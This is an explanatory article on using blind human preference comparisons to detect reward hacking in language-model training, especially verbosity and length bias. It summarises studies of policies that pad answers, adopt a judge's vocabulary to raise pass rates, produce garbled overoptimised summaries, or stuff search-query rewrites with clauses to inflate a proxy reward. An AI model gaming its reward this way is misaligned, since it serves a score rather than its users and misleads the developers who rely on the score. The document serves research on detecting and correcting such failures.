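# Blind Preference Evaluation as a Check on Reward Hacking Through Verbosity

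## What is a proxy reward, and how does a blind comparison test it?

Blind preference evaluation tests whether training has improved a language model's answers or only raised their score. A person reads two answers to the same prompt, without knowing which system wrote which, and picks the better one. Researchers use these votes to check the automatic score that guides training, because a model can learn to raise that score with answers that people like less. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) rank exploiting writing style, especially by making answers longer, as the most common form of this problem.

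Developers train language models against a proxy reward, a number that a computer can produce for any answer and that stands in for what people want. They use a proxy because no one can fully define a good answer, and paying people to grade every answer in a training run would be slow and expensive. The reward may come from a model of human judgements, another language model's verdicts, or a program that runs tests on code. It may also come from a checklist of criteria that a judge model (a language model acting as grader) marks as met or unmet, as in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A reward built from human judgements is the easiest to check, because developers can later test it with the same kind of votes they used to build it.

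### From votes to a trained model

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the sequence to summarizing Reddit posts, and later projects largely kept the same sequence. They started with a language model that already imitated human-written summaries. Raters read a post with two candidate summaries and recorded which was better and how sure they were. The team released 64,832 of these comparisons.

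Next, the team trained a reward model, a language model with one extra layer at the end so that it takes in a post and a summary and outputs a single number. Training adjusted it until the summary that the rater chose tended to get the higher number. Finally, the team trained the policy, the language model whose behaviour they wanted to change. The policy wrote summaries, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm made high-scoring summaries more likely. In this last stage, the reward model alone did the scoring, on summaries written after the raters had voted.

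The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired contests, connects the votes to the numbers. If answer A has reward r_A and answer B has reward r_B, then

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so A should win about 73 of every 100 votes. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88%, and 3 gives 95%. Training the reward model means choosing its parameters so that this formula gives a high probability to the votes the raters cast.

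Only the difference between the two scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%. A reward therefore has no natural zero, and a training run's reward of 4 means little without the starting model's score. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scale so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

### Three ways of raising the score

Best-of-n sampling optimises for reward without further training the policy. The system draws n answers from the policy, scores each with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. As n grows, the choice depends more on the reward model, including its mistakes.

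Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, usually with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Stiennon and colleagues maximised

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y for prompt x, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The penalty keeps the answers varied, and it keeps them close to the kind of text that the reward model saw in its own training. Its strength differs a good deal between projects. Stiennon and colleagues set β at 0.05 in their main runs, while Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used 0.001 and thought that they might not have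 needed it at all. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that in their experiments the penalty had much the same effect on quality as stopping the training early. A penalty of that sort limits how far a policy can follow a faulty reward. It does not repair the reward.

Direct preference optimisation drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the best policy under the penalised objective determines the reward, as β log[π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)] plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so that term cancels. Developers can then fit the policy directly to the votes, by making chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely relative to the starting model. The policy still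 has an implicit reward, which may still fail to match what people want.

### Reward hacking, overoptimisation and verbosity

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the intended goal, or that harm it. Researchers disagree about how much harm the term requires. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines it as optimisation of an imperfect proxy that leads to poor performance on the true reward, and calls a proxy "unhackable" if raising it can never lower the true reward. This condition is so strong that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy and a true reward can meet it only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a definition also needs a threshold of true reward below which the term applies, because a result can fall short of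 the best possible without being a hack.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) notes that an exploit can also leave true quality unchanged. In one production system, a prompt change raised a judge model's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. The broad sense, which includes such cases, is more useful for questions of length, because a policy that doubles the length of its answers without gaining readers' approval still takes more of their time.

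Overoptimisation is training past the point at which further proxy reward lowers true quality. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A faulty proxy does not always lead to overoptimisation. Wahi notes that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a fixed constant gives every answer the wrong score but still ranks them all correctly, so picking the highest-scoring answer does no damage.

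Verbosity is length that adds nothing the reader needs. If someone asks whether a cake recipe for four can serve six, "Yes, multiply every quantity by one and a half" answers the question. Adding that the larger cake will need longer in the oven makes the answer longer but not verbose, because the cook can use the warning. A paragraph that restates the question, praises it and offers more help is padding. Wang and colleagues list repeated statements, elaborate formatting and empty phrases as the usual forms of padding.

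Whether a detail is useful or padding depends on the task and the reader. A definition that a beginner needs is padding to a specialist. Stiennon and colleagues observe that a shorter or a longer summary may be better, depending on how much a reader values conciseness against coverage. A word count cannot determine which is better, so someone has to read the answers.

### What blinding hides, and what it cannot

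In a blind pairwise comparison, the rater sees a prompt and two answers under neutral labels, such as the "A" and "B" used by Bai and colleagues. The labels conceal which system wrote each answer, so a rater who expects the newer model to be better cannot use them to favor it. The rater should not see reward scores either. Seeing 3.1 beside one answer and 1.4 beside the other would encourage the rater to agree with the scores, which would make the votes a poor test of them. Stiennon and colleagues also used blinding in a side experiment, in which labelers made small edits to improve summaries and different labelers compared the old and new versions without knowing which was which.

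Researchers more easily forget to hide their hypothesis from raters. Raters who hear that a study concerns padding will look for it, and may mark down long answers they would otherwise have liked. Researchers who vote on their own systems have a similar problem. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), a paper on image generators, sensibly keeps the reward used in training separate from the automatic evaluators used in testing. However, its human comparison covers only 30 prompts and relies on a single annotator, one of the paper's authors, who knew which result would support the paper no matter what the screen hid.

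Blinding cannot hide an answer's length from raters, who can see that one answer runs to six paragraphs and the other to one. A habitual opening phrase may even reveal which system wrote an answer. Hiding length would mean cutting or rewriting the answers, and the raters would then be judging something that the policy did not write. Blinding therefore guards against raters' expectations about the systems but does not reduce any preference for long answers.

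### The logic of the check

The reward predicts which answers people will prefer, and a blind comparison tests that prediction. A checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy at one point in training) and the starting model answer the same prompts. The Bradley-Terry model converts each pair of rewards into a probability that the checkpoint's answer wins. The average of these probabilities is the predicted win rate, the share of comparisons the checkpoint should win, with ties usually counted as half. Blind raters then vote on the same pairs of answers, and their votes give an observed win rate. A gap between the two rates is evidence that the reward no longer tracks what people prefer.

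The invented figures below show how to interpret such a gap. For simplicity, the checkpoint's lead in reward is the same on every prompt.

| Checkpoint | Lead in reward over the starting model | Predicted win rate | Blind win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | 73% | 71% |
| Middle | 2 | 88% | 74% |
| Late | 3 | 95% | 61% |

At the early checkpoint the two columns match, within the noise expected from a limited number of votes. At the middle checkpoint the gain implied by the reward is much larger than the one the raters find, but the answers have not become worse. The late checkpoint is the serious case, because the reward has risen while the raters' preference has fallen. Wahi treats this combination of a rising proxy and falling independently assessed quality as the working signal of overoptimisation. The late checkpoint still beats the starting model, so a team that compared only the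 beginning and the end of the run would have reported a success and missed the decline.

Comparing win rates also puts proxy reward and true quality on a common scale, which Wahi warns is necessary for subtracting one from the other to make sense. Raw rewards and human votes do not share a scale. Because the lead in reward varies between prompts, it matters whether one averages the leads before or after converting them to win rates. If a checkpoint leads by 4 on one prompt and trails by 2 on another, the formula predicts win rates of 98% and 12%, which average 55%. Applying the formula to the average lead of 1 gives 73% instead, which can create a gap between predicted and actual win rates that has nothing to do with hacking.

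A reward that exaggerates every difference will also produce a gap, even if it ranks all answers correctly. It therefore helps to know how well the reward predicted votes before training began to optimize against it. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model trained only on helpfulness votes predicted choices very well on held-out comparisons from the same data. They trusted this result only within the range of scores they had tested, and training pushes the policy towards the top of that range and beyond. Even a well-founded gap shows only that something in the answers, possibly length, raises the reward without winning votes.

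### Why the votes must be new

The votes that trained the reward model cannot test it, because its parameters were chosen to agree with them. Holding out some of the original votes helps only partly, because those votes concern answers from older models. The reward model may score those answers accurately but still misjudge the ones the policy writes after thousands of steps of training to increase the reward.

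Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from his course on training from human feedback, distinguishes overfitting from overoptimisation. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on held-out examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy earns more reward even on unseen prompts, but higher reward no longer corresponds to greater user satisfaction. Rising reward on held-out prompts is therefore not evidence that users are more satisfied.

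A second reward model is a cheaper substitute for human comparison. Bai and colleagues split their comparison data in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained policies against one model and scored them with the other. They did not regard the results as conclusive, since both models may fail in the same places. If raters in both halves tended to favour long answers, both models could learn to do so, and the second would give high scores to the padding that the first had encouraged. The rigorous test, according to Bai and colleagues, is to save snapshots of the policy throughout training, including the initial one, and have people compare them.

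Fresh votes are still an imperfect measure. The raters in that project often preferred answers containing broken web links, because few of them checked the links. Wahi advises stating what an independent evaluation measures rather than treating it as infallible. Votes also stop being independent once a reward model has been trained on them. Bai and colleagues later added their model comparisons to the training data, which is reasonable when labels are expensive, but the next policy then needs a new set of votes to test it.

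## Why can a longer answer raise the reward and lower human preference?

Raters often prefer a longer answer because it covers a case or explains a step that the shorter one left out. A reward model trained on their votes learns to score long answers higher. Past some length, readers would prefer a shorter answer, but the votes may include too few very long answers for the reward model to learn where that point is. If so, the reward keeps rising with length, and training pushes the policy to write longer answers than readers want.

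### How length becomes a cue

In preference datasets, the longer answer wins only somewhat more than half the time. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports how often it won in three public datasets. In WebGPT, where people voted on long-form answers to open questions, the longer answer won 55.7% of the time. In Stack, which pairs answers from the Stack Exchange technical forums and uses upvotes to pick the winner, it won 59.6% of the time. It won 63.1% of the time in RLCD, a set of dialogues with no human votes, where the winner is the reply that a language model wrote under the more favourable prompt. The raters whom Stiennon and colleagues hired to compare summaries also somewhat preferred longer ones.

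The reward models relied on length far more than those figures justify. Singhal and colleagues trained one on each dataset, had it score eight answers to the same prompt, and measured the correlation between score and length. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means the score rises in a straight line with length. The correlation was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. The WebGPT model predicted only 61.5% of held-out votes correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

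Part of the reason is that a reward model learns much more easily from some votes than from others. Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the model's scores for the winning and losing answers in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. Where the gap was wide and in the right direction, the longer answer had usually won. Where the model was confidently wrong, it had nearly always scored the longer answer higher although the shorter one had won. The model may therefore have learned a rule about length from a small number of easy pairs and very little from the many harder ones.

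The team also tried removing the surplus of long winners by discarding pairs until long and short winners were equally common at every difference in length. The correlation with length disappeared on WebGPT and Stack. Accuracy on WebGPT fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On Stack it fell from 70% to 61.9%, still well above guessing, so a reward model can learn something besides length from that data. On RLCD the correlation hardly moved, from 0.67 to 0.62, so the surplus was not the only thing tying the scores to length.

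Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in *Loose lips sink ships* when they plotted reward against length for 4,000 answers, using a reward model trained on Anthropic's public votes about helpfulness and harmlessness. They treat length as a confounder, a variable so closely tied to the real cause that the data alone cannot separate their effects. In the cake example, the answer with the extra warning about oven time is both longer and more useful, so we cannot tell from a vote for it which property the voter preferred. Length is also much easier to detect than usefulness, so the reward model can use it as a shortcut.

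Shen and colleagues point out that a reward model that relies on length can do very well on held-out votes and still fail on answers from a different source, such as a policy that has started adding words without adding content. Held-out votes don't reveal this reliance because the longer answers in them, like those in the training votes, tend to contain more of what people want.

Based on this diagnosis, they propose training two scorers together, a large one and a much smaller one that receives a scrambled version of the text. The scrambling is meant to leave the small scorer with little to learn except length, so that the large one is less likely to learn it. They then discard the small scorer and train the policy against the large one. In their plots, the large scorer's rewards are spread more evenly across lengths than those of an ordinary reward model.

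In the last step, the policy moves towards answer lengths that few of the votes covered. In all three runs by Singhal and colleagues, the trained policy's answers were longer on average than those in the comparison data, at 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 169 for WebGPT, 257 against 236 for Stack, and 94 against 45 for RLCD. These averages show the policy moving towards the long end of the raters' range, where the reward model had fewer votes to learn from, though they cannot prove that it left the range altogether.

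### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, as an illustration. Suppose that the value of an answer depends only on its length, L words. For human readers the value is

V(L) = 2 ln(L/100) − L/150,

and the reward model's score is

R(L) = 2 ln(L/100) − L/600.

The logarithm represents the benefit of extra words, which diminishes as the answer gets longer. Doubling the length adds 1.39 points whether the answer grows from 100 words to 200 or from 600 to 1,200. The second term represents the effort of reading. It subtracts 1/150 of a point per word from human preference, but only a quarter of that from the reward.

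Each curve peaks at the length L where one more word adds as much as it subtracts. The readers' curve peaks at 300 words, where 2/L = 1/150, and the reward model's curve peaks at 1,200 words, where 2/L = 1/600.

| Length in words | Value to readers | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.67 | −0.17 |
| 300 | 0.20 | 1.70 |
| 600 | −0.42 | 2.58 |
| 900 | −1.61 | 2.89 |
| 1,200 | −3.03 | 2.97 |

The Bradley-Terry formula converts these differences into preference rates. Between 100 and 300 words, the value to readers rises by 0.86, so they prefer the longer answer about 70% of the time. The reward rises by 1.86, which gives a predicted rate of 87%. The reward overstates the margin but ranks the two answers correctly, so a developer who tested it only in this range would have little reason to distrust it.

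Between 300 and 900 words, the reward rises by another 1.20, which corresponds to a predicted 77% of the votes for the longer answer. However, the value to readers falls by 1.80, and they choose the longer answer about 14% of the time. The reward model gives too little weight to the effort of reading at every length, but below 300 words the benefit of more coverage is large enough to hide the error.

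At 300 words, the length readers prefer, an extra word adds nothing for them but still raises the reward by 0.005. Optimizing the reward therefore still pushes the policy toward longer answers. A KL penalty would keep the policy at 300 words only by coincidence, because the penalty does not depend on readers' preferences.

Here too, comparing the policy only with the starting model would hide the decline. A policy whose answers grow from 100 words to 600 would still win 56% of blind votes against the starting model, but only 35% against a checkpoint saved when its answers were 300 words long.

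The example is simpler than real answers, in which one added paragraph may be worth reading and the next may not. It also assumes that the reward model estimates the benefit of added text correctly and only the drawback incorrectly, but a real reward model may get both wrong.

### How much of the reward gain was length?

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the reward gain from training came from longer answers, using policies built on Llama-7B, an open model from early 2023 that is small by current standards. They sorted the answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared average rewards within each bin. Answers in the same bin are nearly the same length, so length explains little or nothing of an improvement within a bin. The rest of the gain came from answers moving into longer bins, where rewards were already higher before training.

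They also trained with a reward that depended only on length, 1 − |length/target − 1|, with targets of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly the target length earned the maximum of 1, and the reward fell as answers got shorter or longer. As a cruder comparison, they drew eight answers from the untrained policy and kept the longest.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
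|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reward gain that remained at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Simulated win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Simulated win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Simulated win rate, longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. This estimate is uncertain because the answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length, which left few bins in which to compare them. The team therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the WebGPT policy's answers to about 120 tokens. The share of the gain that remained when comparing answers of equal length rose to only 15%. On Stack, the starting answers were already close to the length limit, so lengthening them could add less reward.

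This method attributes to length everything that comes with a longer answer, including a useful new paragraph. The 98% on WebGPT is the share of the gain that disappears when one compares answers of similar length, and some of that gain may have come from useful content rather than padding.

The win rates in the table come from AlpacaFarm, which uses a panel of 12 simulated annotators, all running on OpenAI's models, to choose between two answers. The team tested 500 prompts per dataset and warned that the simulated judge might itself favour length. The results therefore cannot show whether human readers liked the longer answers or were tired of them.

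In the length-only run, a reward with no information about content matched the learned reward under a test that many researchers were then using in place of human votes. That test could not distinguish a policy trained on learned preferences from one trained to hit a word count.

The judge's choices depend on more than length. On WebGPT, the policy trained only for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest-of-eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains the difference, because it rules out repetitive filler and leaves fuller description as the easiest way to reach the target length. When they removed the penalty, the length-only policy's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, but stayed at 58% on Stack.

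### Changing the length of the same answer

A correlation between reward and length does not show how a reward model's score would change if only the length changed. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by altering answers one feature at a time and showing the same pairs to reward models and people. The features were length, structure (mainly the use of lists), jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness.

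To make a pair of answers of different lengths, the language model GPT-4o first answered a question, then was told to make its answer longer without changing anything else. It then shortened the longer version under the same instruction. The team compared the two rewrites and set the original aside, so both answers had the traces that rewriting by a language model leaves, such as smoother phrasing.

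They made the other pairs in the same way. For vagueness, the first rewrite had to mention many aspects of the subject without discussing any in detail. The second had to discuss one aspect in depth at roughly the same length, so that the vaguer answer was not simply the longer one.

To test length, structure and jargon, the team used 100 real questions from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. For vagueness, they used 100 research questions about language processing, 78 of them written by people. Four open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, scored every pair. All four were trained on the same large preference dataset, so their scores are not independent evidence. Three people judged each pair, and the team used the majority judgment.

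| Altered answer | Reward models chose it | Human majority chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| More structured | 89.5% | the same share |
| Vaguer | about 61% | far less often |
| More jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |

Length gave the clearest result. The reward models scored the lengthened answer higher in three out of five pairs, while people preferred it in one out of three. After the team set aside ties and split votes, 89 length pairs remained, so the human figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Even at the top of that margin, people preferred the shorter answer more often than not.

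In WebGPT, by contrast, the longer answer won slightly more than half the votes. The different questions and raters may account for some of the change, but the confounding that Shen and colleagues describe would produce the same reversal. In naturally written answers, extra length tends to bring extra content. When a rewriting instruction removes most of the content but keeps the length, human readers no longer prefer the longer answers, but the reward models still score them higher.

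The paper did not completely separate length from content and style. In its sample pair on the benefits of exercise, the long version includes details missing from the short one, such as jogging, cycling and thirty minutes a day. It is also much harder to read, with phrases such as "muscular fortification through resistance training". People who rejected an answer like that may have objected to its style as much as to its length.

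People and reward models both favored the more structured answer about nine times in ten, and their choices differed on only 12.6% of pairs. So a reward model's higher scores for lists don't by themselves show a gap between reward and human preference.

On vagueness, the reward models and the human majority disagreed on more than half the pairs, one of the highest rates in the study. The human judgments are weaker evidence for vagueness than for length. Paid raters judged the other features, but the vagueness pairs required expert knowledge, so three of the paper's authors, who knew what the study was testing, judged them.

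The preference data partly explains this. When only one answer was structured, the raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The five features' correlation with choices on the altered pairs averaged +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for humans. For length, however, the correlation with human choices was about the same in the training data as on the altered pairs, where people mostly rejected the longer answer. It therefore seems unlikely that these reward models learned to favor length because longer answers won more often overall in the training data. They may have learned it from a small set of easy pairs, as in the earlier work on WebGPT, but Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test that.

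To test a correction, the researchers had GPT-4o pad rejected answers from the training data, then trained the reward models further on pairs in which the padded answer lost. The rate at which the models chose the longer answer fell by about 15 points, bringing it much closer to the human rate. Disagreement with the human majority on individual pairs fell by only 3.4 points, and the uncertainty range for that figure easily includes zero. A reward model can therefore choose the longer answer about as often as people do and still disagree with them about when the longer answer is better.

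These results all come from fixed pairs of answers. No policy was trained against these reward models, so the 60.1% measures the incentive to pad but not how much a policy would pad in response.

### Padding with no reader to please

A reward can favour extra words even when no human rater preferred longer text. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at TikTok, where a language model rewrites search queries. When a user searches after watching a video, the model uses the query and the last video watched to write a more specific query of up to 30 tokens. Only a ranking system uses the result.

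The team thought annotators could not reliably judge which of two rewrites is better, so they built the reward from user behaviour. An existing relevance model scores how well the rewrite matches videos that users clicked, and how well it matches videos that users saw and ignored. The reward is roughly the first score divided by the second.

During a pilot, the rewrites grew longer each week and more of them hit the 30-token limit, while the reward kept improving. The team examined the rewrites and found that the policy had learned to add clauses covering several things the user might have meant. In an invented example, someone who watches a video about sourdough and searches for "starter" might get the rewrite "sourdough starter recipe, or feeding a starter, or buying a starter kit".

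The relevance model gave slightly higher scores to queries that shared more words with a video. Clicked videos tended to cover more of the possible meanings than ignored ones, so the added clauses raised the numerator of the fraction and barely changed the denominator. The length limit made this worse because the relevance model scored only the first 30 tokens, so running past the limit didn't lower a rewrite's reward.

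The correction was small. The team multiplied the reward by (25/L)^0.05 for rewrites longer than 25 tokens, and by a further 0.98 if the limit cut the rewrite off. A rewrite that hit the limit lost just under 3% of its reward.

To measure the effect, they trained two versions on the same week of data, one with the penalty and one without. The penalty reduced the average length from 27.6 tokens to 22.9 and the share of rewrites that hit the limit from 82% to 38%. Although padding had been inflating relevance to clicked videos, the shorter rewrites raised its average from 0.374 to 0.394 when tested on the following week's searches.

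Automatic monitors of length and cut-offs uncovered the problem without blind votes. The problem can arise whenever the proxy gives credit for something that extra words can supply. In this case, the proxy gave credit for overlapping keywords. A checklist that awards a point for every item an answer includes also encourages longer answers.

### Short answers can be hard to read too

Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, attribute much of the difficulty of reading AI-written text to compression, which complicates the case for shorter answers and for a length penalty in every reward. They collected chats, coding sessions and essays from 14 models, nine of them at or near the frontier, and counted constructions that earlier research had linked to difficult reading. These include long strings of nouns, nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"),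 and clauses that leave out an optional "that".

All nine leading models used more rare word sequences than human writers did, and more often paired lifeless subjects with verbs that normally require a living one. To check whether the content required this wording, the team translated the text into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but changes the words. Most of the difficult constructions became less common, so the models could usually have said the same thing more plainly.

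The team then tested a possible cause in a small experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Most of the sentences had a shorter and a longer form, both correct, and the reward included a penalty on length. When the choice was whether to include "that", the model trained without a KL penalty settled on the short form in over 98% of cases, however small the length penalty was. Human writers choose between the two forms according to context.

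The habit also spread to phrases not seen in training where "that" is optional, but to only one of four unrelated constructions. The shift was more gradual with a KL penalty.

This is consistent with the evidence on padding. Clark and colleagues accept that training on human feedback tends to reward longer answers, but they suspect that the compression comes from training on mathematics and code, where a program checks the result and no reader has to follow the text. This is a hypothesis, since they could not observe how the leading models were trained. The trend is also not inevitable, as Claude Opus 5.5 had lower rates than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons.

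The worked example subtracted the same 1/150 of a point for every word, but in real text some words take longer to read than others. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) predicted reading times for 496 articles by human writers and for versions rewritten by a language model that was told to keep the information. The rewrites were shorter and had a slightly lower predicted total reading time, but a higher predicted time per word. They used longer and rarer words.

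The two studies differ on how predictable the wording was. Cekini and colleagues found that words in the rewrites were easier to predict from their context, while Clark and colleagues found more unusual word sequences in chats and code. The difference may come from the kind of text or from how each team measured predictability.

Neither team tested these texts on readers. Clark and colleagues counted constructions, and Cekini and colleagues predicted reading times with a model trained on eye-tracking records. Whether people would vote against the denser versions is still untested, so a developer who has just added a length penalty has good reason to run the blind comparison again.

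## What happened when rising rewards were checked against human votes?

In the invented tables above, reward keeps rising while human preference peaks and then falls. Stiennon and colleagues observed this pattern with real raters in 2020, using summaries of Reddit posts. They trained policies against one reward model, some lightly and some heavily, and asked raters to compare the results with summaries written by people. Raters chose the heavily optimized policies' summaries less often, even though the reward model scored them higher. Length probably contributed little to this drop, because the task limited summaries to 48 tokens.

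### The raters and their task

The team hired raters through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge, and paid them by the hour rather than per comparison. New raters practised on a shared set of summaries. For some of these, they learned straight away which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept the raters who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

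Before comparing two summaries, raters wrote down their interpretation of each without seeing the post. They then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance. Capturing the essence of the post came first and concision fifth, so these raters had less reason than a hurried reader to mark a summary down for extra words.

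On one set of pairs, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73%. The raters had evidently learned the researchers' standard, so their votes reflect that standard and may differ from what Reddit's own readers want.

It is also unclear how blind the main comparisons were. Raters chose between "summary A" and "summary B", but Stiennon and colleagues explicitly report blinding only for the side experiment with edited summaries.

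### Where the votes turned

For the overoptimisation experiment, the team used an earlier reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about 47,000 comparisons. They varied the strength of optimisation by changing β, the weight of the KL penalty. A policy trained with β at 0.10 ended at a KL divergence of 3.8 from the starting model, one at 0.07 reached 9.4, and one at 0.05 reached 19. One policy went as far as 250.

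The divergence covers the whole summary, so dividing it by the number of tokens gives the average per token. In a 48-token summary, a divergence of 19 means that the policy gives each token it writes, on a geometric average, about 1.5 times the probability that the starting model would. At a divergence of 250, the factor is about 180, and the policy is writing text that the starting model would almost never produce.

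Raters compared summaries from these policies with the human-written ones. The team used the reward model's scores to predict each policy's share of the votes, then plotted the predicted and actual shares against KL divergence. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, the actual share fell behind the prediction and then declined, and eventually policies with higher rewards received fewer votes. Stiennon and colleagues show the peak on a graph but do not give its position in numbers.

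Training can still improve a policy's summaries a lot before raters' preference for them starts to fall. The team trained its final policies against later reward models and stopped at divergences of 18 and 14. Raters preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) later used openly released models to reproduce the gains from this kind of training and their growth with model size.

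The training data suggests why the reward model failed at high divergence. Only about one comparison in eighteen included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and that policy had a divergence of just 1.8. The best-of-n summaries in the data had a divergence of at most 3.2. At a divergence of 250, the reward model was scoring a kind of text that no rater had voted on.

The team also used votes to compare proxies. With best-of-n sampling, they chose among up to 2,048 summaries using either a reward model or ROUGE, which automatically measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one. Human preference peaked sooner and at a much lower level under ROUGE. The learned reward was therefore the better proxy, even though it failed when the team optimized for it too heavily.

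A drop in a reward model's accuracy on new text is a warning sign that is harder to interpret. When both summaries came from a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained only by imitation, the largest reward model agreed with raters on 69.7% of pairs. On pairs from the policy trained with human feedback, it agreed with them on only 62.3%. But the raters' agreement with one another also fell, from 70.8% to about 60%. The second set of pairs was probably harder to judge, so such a drop doesn't by itself mean that training has exploited the reward model. A developer also needs to know how well people agree on the same pairs.

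### Could length explain the fall?

Length affected the votes. The trained policies wrote summaries towards the upper end of the permitted length, longer than the human-written ones. When the team statistically adjusted for length, the preference for their 6.7-billion-parameter policy over the human-written summaries fell by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65%. Differences in length accounted for about a third of that policy's advantage over a model of the same size trained only by imitation.

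The reward models chose the longer summary slightly more often than people did. The figures below give the share of pairs in which the longer summary was chosen. In each row, both summaries in a pair came from the same model.

| Source of the summaries | Raters | Reward model, 1.3 billion parameters | Reward model, 6.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation-trained, 1.3 billion | 54.4% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
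| Imitation-trained, 6.7 billion | 56.9% | 59.5% | 60.3% |
| Trained on human feedback, 6.7 billion | 55.8% | 62.0% | 59.8% |

In the side experiment, raters compared summaries before and after small improvements. The larger reward model underrated improvements that made the summary shorter. People chose the shorter, improved version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% to 66% of the time (the paper gives both figures). When the improvement made the summary longer, the reward model scored the improved version higher 89% of the time, the same rate at which people chose it.

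That bias could push a policy to pad its summaries, but it can't explain the collapse in votes. A limit of 48 tokens allows about 35 words, which take seconds to read. Ordinary policies were already writing near that limit while raters still liked their summaries, so later policies could not have made theirs much longer. Raters also tended to prefer the longer summary within the permitted range, so extra length should have won votes.

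The summaries themselves suggest a different cause. In one of the eight printed examples, the human summary describes a 28-year-old man who wants to learn gymnastics. The overoptimised policy's summary of the same post begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest" and runs to 34 words, twice as many as the human one. But the policy's summary of another post, about a girlfriend who keeps talking to her ex, is just as garbled, and it has only 30 words to the human summary's 64.

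All eight summaries contain the phrase "negatively effecting" and end with a plea for help, usually misspelled. Six mention an attempted compromise. Stiennon and colleagues describe the summaries as long and low in quality, but say they still convey the rough gist of each post.

The pleas may come from the mix of posts in the training data. In a separate test on posts about embarrassing mishaps, where nobody is asking for advice, the team added "What should I do?" to human-written summaries. A 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the question higher about two thirds of the time. More than half the posts in the training set came from a forum for relationship problems, where such a question usually fits. The overoptimised policy seems to have exploited a related weakness everywhere.

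These stock phrases are padding. Removing them would shorten the gymnastics summary but leave its bad grammar and its claim that the man is stubbornly putting things off. The experiment is good evidence that human votes can expose a failing reward, but poor evidence that people turn against a policy because its answers are too long, since the length limit prevented such answers.

### Curves drawn without people

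Tracing a full curve with human votes is expensive because each point needs many votes and the differences between points may be small. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" standard. Every measure of true quality in their experiments is a score from that model.

The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The team trained smaller reward models on these labels, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimised a policy against each of them. They then tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the results:

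best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

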